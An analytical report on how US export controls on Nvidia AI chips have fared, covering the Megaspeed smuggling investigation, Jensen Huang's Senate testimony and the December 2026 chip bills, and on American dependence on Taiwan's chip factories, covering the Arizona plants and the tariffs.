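How the case reached the Justice Department is in dispute. On November 9, 2026, Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported in the Times that Commerce had stopped its work after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the sequence. Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export licensing, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler instructed them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

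That account relies on the word "after" to link Teter's email to the pause. If the Justice Department asked for the pause, the email need not have caused it, and Nvidia would hardly have wanted a criminal investigation. The email does raise a fair question about why an official of Kessler's rank would let a supplier approach agents who were investigating its customer.

The Times published more in December. Shipping records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received over $800 million of Nvidia technology from October 2025 through February 2026, months after Nvidia said it had blocked sales to the company, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). Servers often pass through several companies, so Nvidia may well have stopped selling to Megaspeed directly, but its chips evidently still reached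 the company. The shipments went to Malaysia and are not, on their own, evidence that anything reached China.

The best evidence that restricted chips have reached Chinese companies comes from a New York Times article by Murphy Zhao, Sui-Lee Wee, Xinyun Wu and Pei-Lin Wu, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The reporters read hundreds of pages of Chinese filings that listed servers as collateral for loans, then matched the serial numbers with records on the manufacturers' websites. They found that nearly 400 servers had gone to three Chinese companies with ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, or her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow exports of the H100 or Blackwell to China, and many of the filings predate Trump's decision on the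 H200.

This check is stronger evidence than anything the unnamed officials said because another reporter could repeat it. But Alice Huang's ties to both sets of companies do not show that these servers came from Megaspeed. The Times could not reach her. Super Micro, which made some of the machines, said it did no business with the companies, and Gigabyte, which made the others, said it was looking into the matter. In March 2026 federal prosecutors had charged three men tied to Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia servers to China. Super Micro said it was cooperating.

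If each server held eight processors, a common design, the 400 servers contained about 3,200 chips, which is very few by Amodei's standard. Experts cited in the October 2025 investigation thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, which would be a serious leak, but the article did not explain how they reached that estimate.

### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspect of helping Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, after Trump intervened. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports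 that he had never acknowledged such smuggling before. In October 2025 Nvidia had said there was no evidence of it.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. His prepared statement, published by CBS News as *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), denied that the company had knowingly sold to firms that diverted chips to China. That denial depends on what Nvidia knew. According to Patience, an analyst who watched the hearing, Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's no-sell list. The Times found that Nvidia's trade compliance team had about three dozen people in a workforce of 42,000.

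Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are. These are sensible steps, but also something of an admission that existing safeguards were inadequate. Governments can count chips, as Sastry and colleagues argued, but the United States has mostly counted them at the first sale and then relied on buyers and middlemen to be honest.

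### Have the controls slowed China?

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, and China may spread its chips over more places, but a fourteenfold difference still suggests a shortage.

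The gap between the models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was about six months behind.

China's best downloadable model is only about three months behind, even though China has far less hardware. That seems to count against the controls, but the comparison leaves out models that American labs have not released. Chinese engineers may also get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with the H800. And Chinese labs have been using Nvidia chips in other countries. The export rules governed where a chip went, so a company in Beijing could rent one in Malaysia without importing anything.

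A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. If they are right, a lack of computing power holds back Chinese labs, and the three-month gap partly reflects American chips that the controls did not reach. It would then be hard to say the controls have achieved much so far, but too early to call them a failure.

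### The bills of December 2026

Banks had meanwhile come back with a tougher bill. In July 2026 he got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). On December 3, shortly before Huang testified, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final defence package. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes what the three would do:

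| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; targets remote use by Chinese firms; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives partner countries 150 days to align their rules |

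The OVERWATCH Act would change little for Blackwell chips at first, because the government already blocks their export to China. But a president can reverse that policy alone, as Trump did with the H200, whereas changing a statute would require Congress. The Chip Security Act comes closest to addressing the problem that Megaspeed exposed, because it would track chips after the first sale. It would also be useful to a regulator who cared about safety but not about slowing China. The MATCH Act targets Huawei's ability to replace Nvidia, which is the weak point in any policy of denying China chips.

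At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and he challenged Huang for now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final defence package. The Banking Committee had authorised a subpoena for commerce secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

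## The industry's dependence on Taiwan

Most of the factories that can make AI chips are in Taiwan. China regards the island as a breakaway territory, and a Chinese blockade could stop chips designed by Nvidia, Apple and others from leaving it. In February 2026, Mickle reported in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that American officials had warned the industry about this risk for years with little effect. He wrote that executives had treated it as an afterthought because they were focused on competition and profit margins.

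### What the world would lose

Mickle reports that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's high-end chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the share was 97%, which Mickle called a slight overstatement of industry estimates. NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* puts TSMC's share at over 90% "by some estimates". Nobody in these accounts defines "high-end", and a narrower definition would probably give a higher share. The difference between 90% and 97% matters because in a blockade buyers could get only the chips made elsewhere, which are 10% of the total by Mickle's figure and 3% by Bessent's. Taiwan makes only about a third of the basic chips used in cars, tractors and pacemakers.

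The article's main new document is a confidential 2022 study of about 20 pages, which the Times reviewed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of the largest American chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to work out what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. The study estimated that American output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

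The percentages and dollar amounts are consistent. If $2.5 trillion is 11% of the American economy, that economy is about $23 trillion, and the Chinese figures imply about $17.5 trillion, both close to the real sizes at the time. The percentages are harder to judge because the article does not give the study's assumptions about how long the cut-off would last or how fast other factories could make up the lost supply. The association's members also stood to gain from chip subsidies, and Biden administration officials who wanted those subsidies had encouraged the study. However, the association kept the results confidential, which is unusual for a lobbying effort. Bloomberg Economics separately put the cost of a conflict at more than $10 trillion worldwide, but that estimate covers the effects of a whole war, not just the loss of chips.

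### Briefings, grants and threats

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. That autumn the White House gave chip executives a classified briefing. They were sceptical, partly because the press had already reported much of the information. They also doubted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would take Taiwan given the damage to China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told executives to reconsider that doubt, and the McKinsey study followed.

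In August 2022 the CHIPS Act gave commerce secretary Gina Raimondo about $50 billion to support American chipmaking. TSMC committed more than $50 billion to a second and third plant in Arizona, Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Texas, and Intel promised to invest up to $100 billion in Ohio. But Apple, Nvidia and others had committed to buy only enough chips to justify three TSMC plants in Arizona, not the three more that TSMC hoped to add. Intel and Samsung had no commitments from customers.

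Raimondo asked the intelligence chiefs for help. In July 2023 William Burns of the CIA and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD in a secure room in Silicon Valley, with Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joining by video. They said China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Cook told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open". The companies still placed no significant new orders. The government later cut Intel's and Samsung's grants by a combined $2.3 billion because the two had not secured the customers their contracts required.

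President Trump preferred to pressure chip companies with threats. In January 2025 his choice for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that TSMC could either invest in Intel and run Intel's factories or build more plants of its own in America. Around the same time, Trump told Huang that he planned tariffs on chips. Wei and Huang agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips made in Arizona, and within weeks TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in America.

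In August the government took 10% of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion it had already promised the company under the CHIPS Act. Under the deal, Intel no longer had to meet certain financial benchmarks. Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple began evaluating Intel's factories. In September Lutnick told chip executives to buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff.

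He also used the threat on Taiwan, which reached a deal with Washington in January 2026 that let Taiwanese chip companies avoid some tariffs if they planned to produce in the United States. Mickle reported that Taiwanese companies would invest an additional $150 billion and that Taiwan would provide $250 billion in credit guarantees. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) instead lists $250 billion in direct investment and another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the supply chain. The direct investment figures would match if Commerce counted the $100 billion that TSMC pledged in 2025 and Mickle did not, but neither explains the difference.

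Much of this history comes from people Mickle does not name:

| Claim | Unnamed sources | Related public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The White House held a classified briefing in autumn 2021 | Seven | Sullivan described the administration's alarm on the record |
| Burns and Haines briefed four chief executives in July 2023 | Five | None cited |
| Companies placed no significant new orders afterwards | Six | The cuts to Intel's and Samsung's grants |
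| TSMC lacked orders for three further Arizona plants | Three | None cited |
| Lutnick gave Wei a choice between Intel and new plants | Two | TSMC's $100 billion pledge |
| Trump told Huang that chip tariffs were coming | Two | Trump's public tariff threats |
| Wei and Huang settled on more Arizona orders | Two | Nvidia's production in Arizona |
| Lutnick demanded that companies buy half their chips in America | Four, all present | None cited |

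The account of Lutnick's demand comes from four people who were in the room. Most of the other sources were "familiar with" a meeting, which can mean that they attended or that somebody told them about it later. The most weakly sourced claim is that Trump told Huang that Xi breathed heavily when the two leaders discussed Taiwan. It comes from one person who was briefed on the conversation between Trump and Huang.

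TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told NPR in October 2025 that the company was expanding in Arizona because customers wanted it to, and avoided crediting pressure from Trump. This contradicts Mickle less than it seems to, because if Nvidia ordered more American-made chips out of fear of tariffs, TSMC would still see those orders as customer demand. The AI boom was also increasing orders everywhere, so TSMC might have built more in Arizona without any threats.

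### Why each company waited

Chips from American plants cost over 25% more, executives told Mickle, because of higher costs for materials, labour and permits. A company that pays the extra alone has lower profits than its competitors or has to charge more, so buyers wait for each other to order. Manufacturers won't build a plant until they have enough orders to fill it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies each buy 1 million chips a year. A chip costs $100 from Taiwan and $125 from an American plant. A manufacturer will build the American plant only if it has orders for 4 million chips a year.

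A company that moved half its purchases to America would pay an extra 500,000 × $25 = $12.5 million a year. Its order alone would fill only an eighth of the plant, so the manufacturer would not build it. If eight companies moved half their purchases, the plant would go ahead, but each would pay $12.5 million a year that the other two companies did not, so each would rather be one of the two that didn't move.

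Coordination is only part of the problem, because a company could take the danger seriously and still decide not to move. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a blockade that would cost each company $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Making half its chips at home might save a company half of that, or $5 million, which is less than the $12.5 million it would pay to do so.

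The country has more reason to pay for protection than each company does. If a blockade would also cost each company's customers and workers $2 billion, the same protection would save them $20 million a year on average. The total benefit would then be $25 million, twice the cost, but most of it would go to people who aren't paying for the protection. Bill Wiseman, who co-leads McKinsey's semiconductor practice, described the executives' view: "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed".

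The CHIPS Act grants made it cheaper to build a plant, but buyers still faced a higher price. Lutnick aimed his tariff threat at those buyers. For example, a 100% tariff on 1 million imported chips would cost a company $100 million, so it would readily pay $12.5 million to avoid the tariff, and its rivals would face the same choice. The threat works only if buyers believe it, and a plant still takes years to build.

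### From Arizona to Taiwan

In October 2025, Huang visited TSMC's Phoenix factory to celebrate Nvidia's first AI chip made in the United States. Mickle pointed out that the chip was not finished.

The Phoenix factory prints the processor's circuits onto a silicon wafer, which yields many separate pieces called dies. The silicon then goes to Taiwan for packaging. For a top Blackwell product, TSMC joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. TSMC calls the technique CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Server makers can use Nvidia's product only after this step. The memory is also foreign. James (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, that nobody makes high-bandwidth memory in the United States.

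*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, the Arizona-made silicon for Nvidia's GB300 was still being flown to Taiwan for packaging, despite volume production in Phoenix.

If a war destroyed TSMC's wafer factories in Taiwan, its Arizona plant would leave the United States with working machines, trained staff and its own supply of silicon. In a blockade today, however, the plant could keep making Blackwell dies but would have nowhere to package them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* concluded that having to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging largely cancels the plant's strategic advantage and leaves a symbolic one. That is about right for now, though a little harsh, because the wafer plant is the more expensive part to build and packaging can follow.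 Packaging has at times limited Nvidia's shipments more than wafer production has, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, so there is little spare capacity to fall back on.

### Did Silicon Valley ignore the danger?

Mickle's reporting supports the charge that most companies knew about the risk of depending on Taiwan but would not pay much to reduce it. The headline's "ignored" is too strong. Executives attended the briefings, their trade group paid for a study, and several companies committed to buy enough chips to support three Arizona plants. Three people told Mickle that Elon Musk sought Tesla's 2025 deal with Samsung's Texas factory because he worried about an attack on Taiwan.

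The companies had some decent reasons beyond price for relying on Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona chips were a generation behind its Taiwanese ones because an unofficial Taiwanese rule required it to introduce its best technology on the island first. Intel and Samsung had fallen behind TSMC, so a company that moved its main product to either of them risked selling something worse than its competitors' products. But companies that wanted to protect their margins would be expected to give the same reasons, so these don't show how seriously anyone took the threat.

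The 2027 date was a weak basis for a business decision. Davidson's warning reflected a belief that Xi wanted his army to be ready to take Taiwan by then, which is different from planning to attack. Mickle noted that many defence planners doubted China could move so soon.

New orders after the July 2023 briefing would not have helped much by 2027. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona plant in 2020 to volume production in late 2024. At that pace, a plant that customers backed in mid-2023 would open around the end of 2027. Orders after the 2021 briefing could have produced chips by early 2026, so the earlier hesitation did more damage. An attack might also come well after 2027, and then the 2023 delay would matter too. Executives who wait for better evidence of an attack will probably get it too late to build new plants.

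Their doubt about Xi's motives resembles an old argument that the chip industry keeps Taiwan safe. People have long called the industry a "silicon shield", NPR reported. China would suffer if a war stopped the factories, and the United States has a strong reason to defend a place its economy depends on. The McKinsey study supports the first claim, since it predicted a larger fall in output for China than for America. Mickle's account supports the second, saying that Washington once saw its commitment to Taiwan as good for the island and risky for the United States, but now sees Taiwan as critical to American economic survival.

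Sullivan replied that Russia had just invaded a neighbour even though doing so badly hurt Russia itself. American export controls may also have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. They stop Chinese companies from buying many of TSMC's best chips, so China has less to lose if those chips disappear. China still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips for phones and cars, though. Nobody can say how much the chip industry has contributed to peace, because American military power and the difficulty of invading an island also discourage an attack.

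If Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack, moving production to the United States makes war somewhat more likely, although a war would then harm Americans less. Taiwan's leaders therefore have good reason to want much less of their chip manufacturing in the United States than the 40% Lutnick wants.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

Washington can enforce its export controls partly because so few companies make advanced chips, but that concentration also gives China a target. TSMC's headquarters and much of its production are less than 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Most of Taiwan's chipmaking is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to an amphibious landing.

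During a blockade of Taiwan, American data centres could keep running the chips they already had, but companies could not add many more or easily replace the ones that failed. China's own chipmakers, though far behind, would still be producing. A long blockade could therefore shrink the American lead in computing power that the export controls are meant to protect, even if China's wider economy suffered more.

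The controls depend on having a small number of manufacturers that Washington can influence, wherever their factories are, and TSMC would be at least as easy to regulate in Phoenix as in Taiwan. Moving some production there reduces the danger from a blockade while keeping the controls in place. The main drawbacks are that American buyers pay more and that Taiwan becomes less secure, if its factories protect it.

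### Arizona and the tariffs in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Wei and Trump broke ground on TSMC's fifth Arizona chip plant. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump said TSMC's total investment was now $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters, in *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), that the total was still $265 billion, because Wei meant money the company had announced in July. The White House continued to use $365 billion. TSMC's figure is more credible, since TSMC is the one investing the money and the Commerce Department had published the same total in July.

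The schedule matters more than the total. The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and, for the packaging company Amkor, Lapedus's *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*. Lower nanometre numbers indicate newer manufacturing processes.

| Arizona site | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
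| TSMC, first plant | 4-nanometre chips | Volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second plant | 3-nanometre chips | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, third plant | 2-nanometre and newer chips | Equipment due from September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| TSMC, fourth plant | Chips | Early construction |
| TSMC, fifth plant | Chips | Groundbreaking in December 2026, no production date |
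| TSMC, first packaging plant | Packaging | Early construction, no production date |
| Amkor, Peoria | Packaging | Production expected in early 2028 |

Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first plant in 2026, but a single device can contain several, and Apple has not said what share of its supply this represents. TSMC (2022) planned to start production at the second plant in 2026, and the US government later gave the date as 2028. The current target falls between those dates. Mickle reported that Wei had promised Lutnick four additional factories by 2028. If he meant working factories, TSMC's current schedule makes that unlikely.

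Companies are finally putting money into chip packaging in the United States. In June TSMC signed a 10-year agreement to buy packaging services from Amkor in Arizona (Amkor, 2026), and in July Nvidia agreed to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion to expand there. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, the TSMC agreement includes CoWoS, the packaging technique Nvidia's AI chips need. If so, some of those chips could be made and packaged in Arizona from 2028, though their memory would still come from abroad. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans three more packaging plants in Chiayi, in the south of the island, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

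That parallel expansion helps explain why heavy American spending barely changes the country's overall share. The industry association SEMI told Mickle that the United States would spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and still have about 10% of world production, as it did in 2020. The forecast covers chips of every kind and predates TSMC's July announcement. The outlook is better for the newest chips, since about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the company completes the plants it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*.

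The tariffs have been much milder than the threats. In January 2026 the government put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that, as a result, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely duty-free in the first half of the year. The Commerce Department's review of the exemption was due by July 1 but had not been published by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). A technology trade group estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Its members have an interest in a high estimate, but a 25% tax on AI chips would make American data centres more expensive.

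In September Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was still coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reported that new tariffs on countries with excess factory capacity, set out in late November, left chips out because the separate chip duty already covers them. The exemption protects the AI boom, but it also removes tariff pressure from the buyers whose orders Arizona most needs. In the invented example, a data-centre company could keep buying every chip from Taiwan, save $12.5 million a year and pay no tariff.
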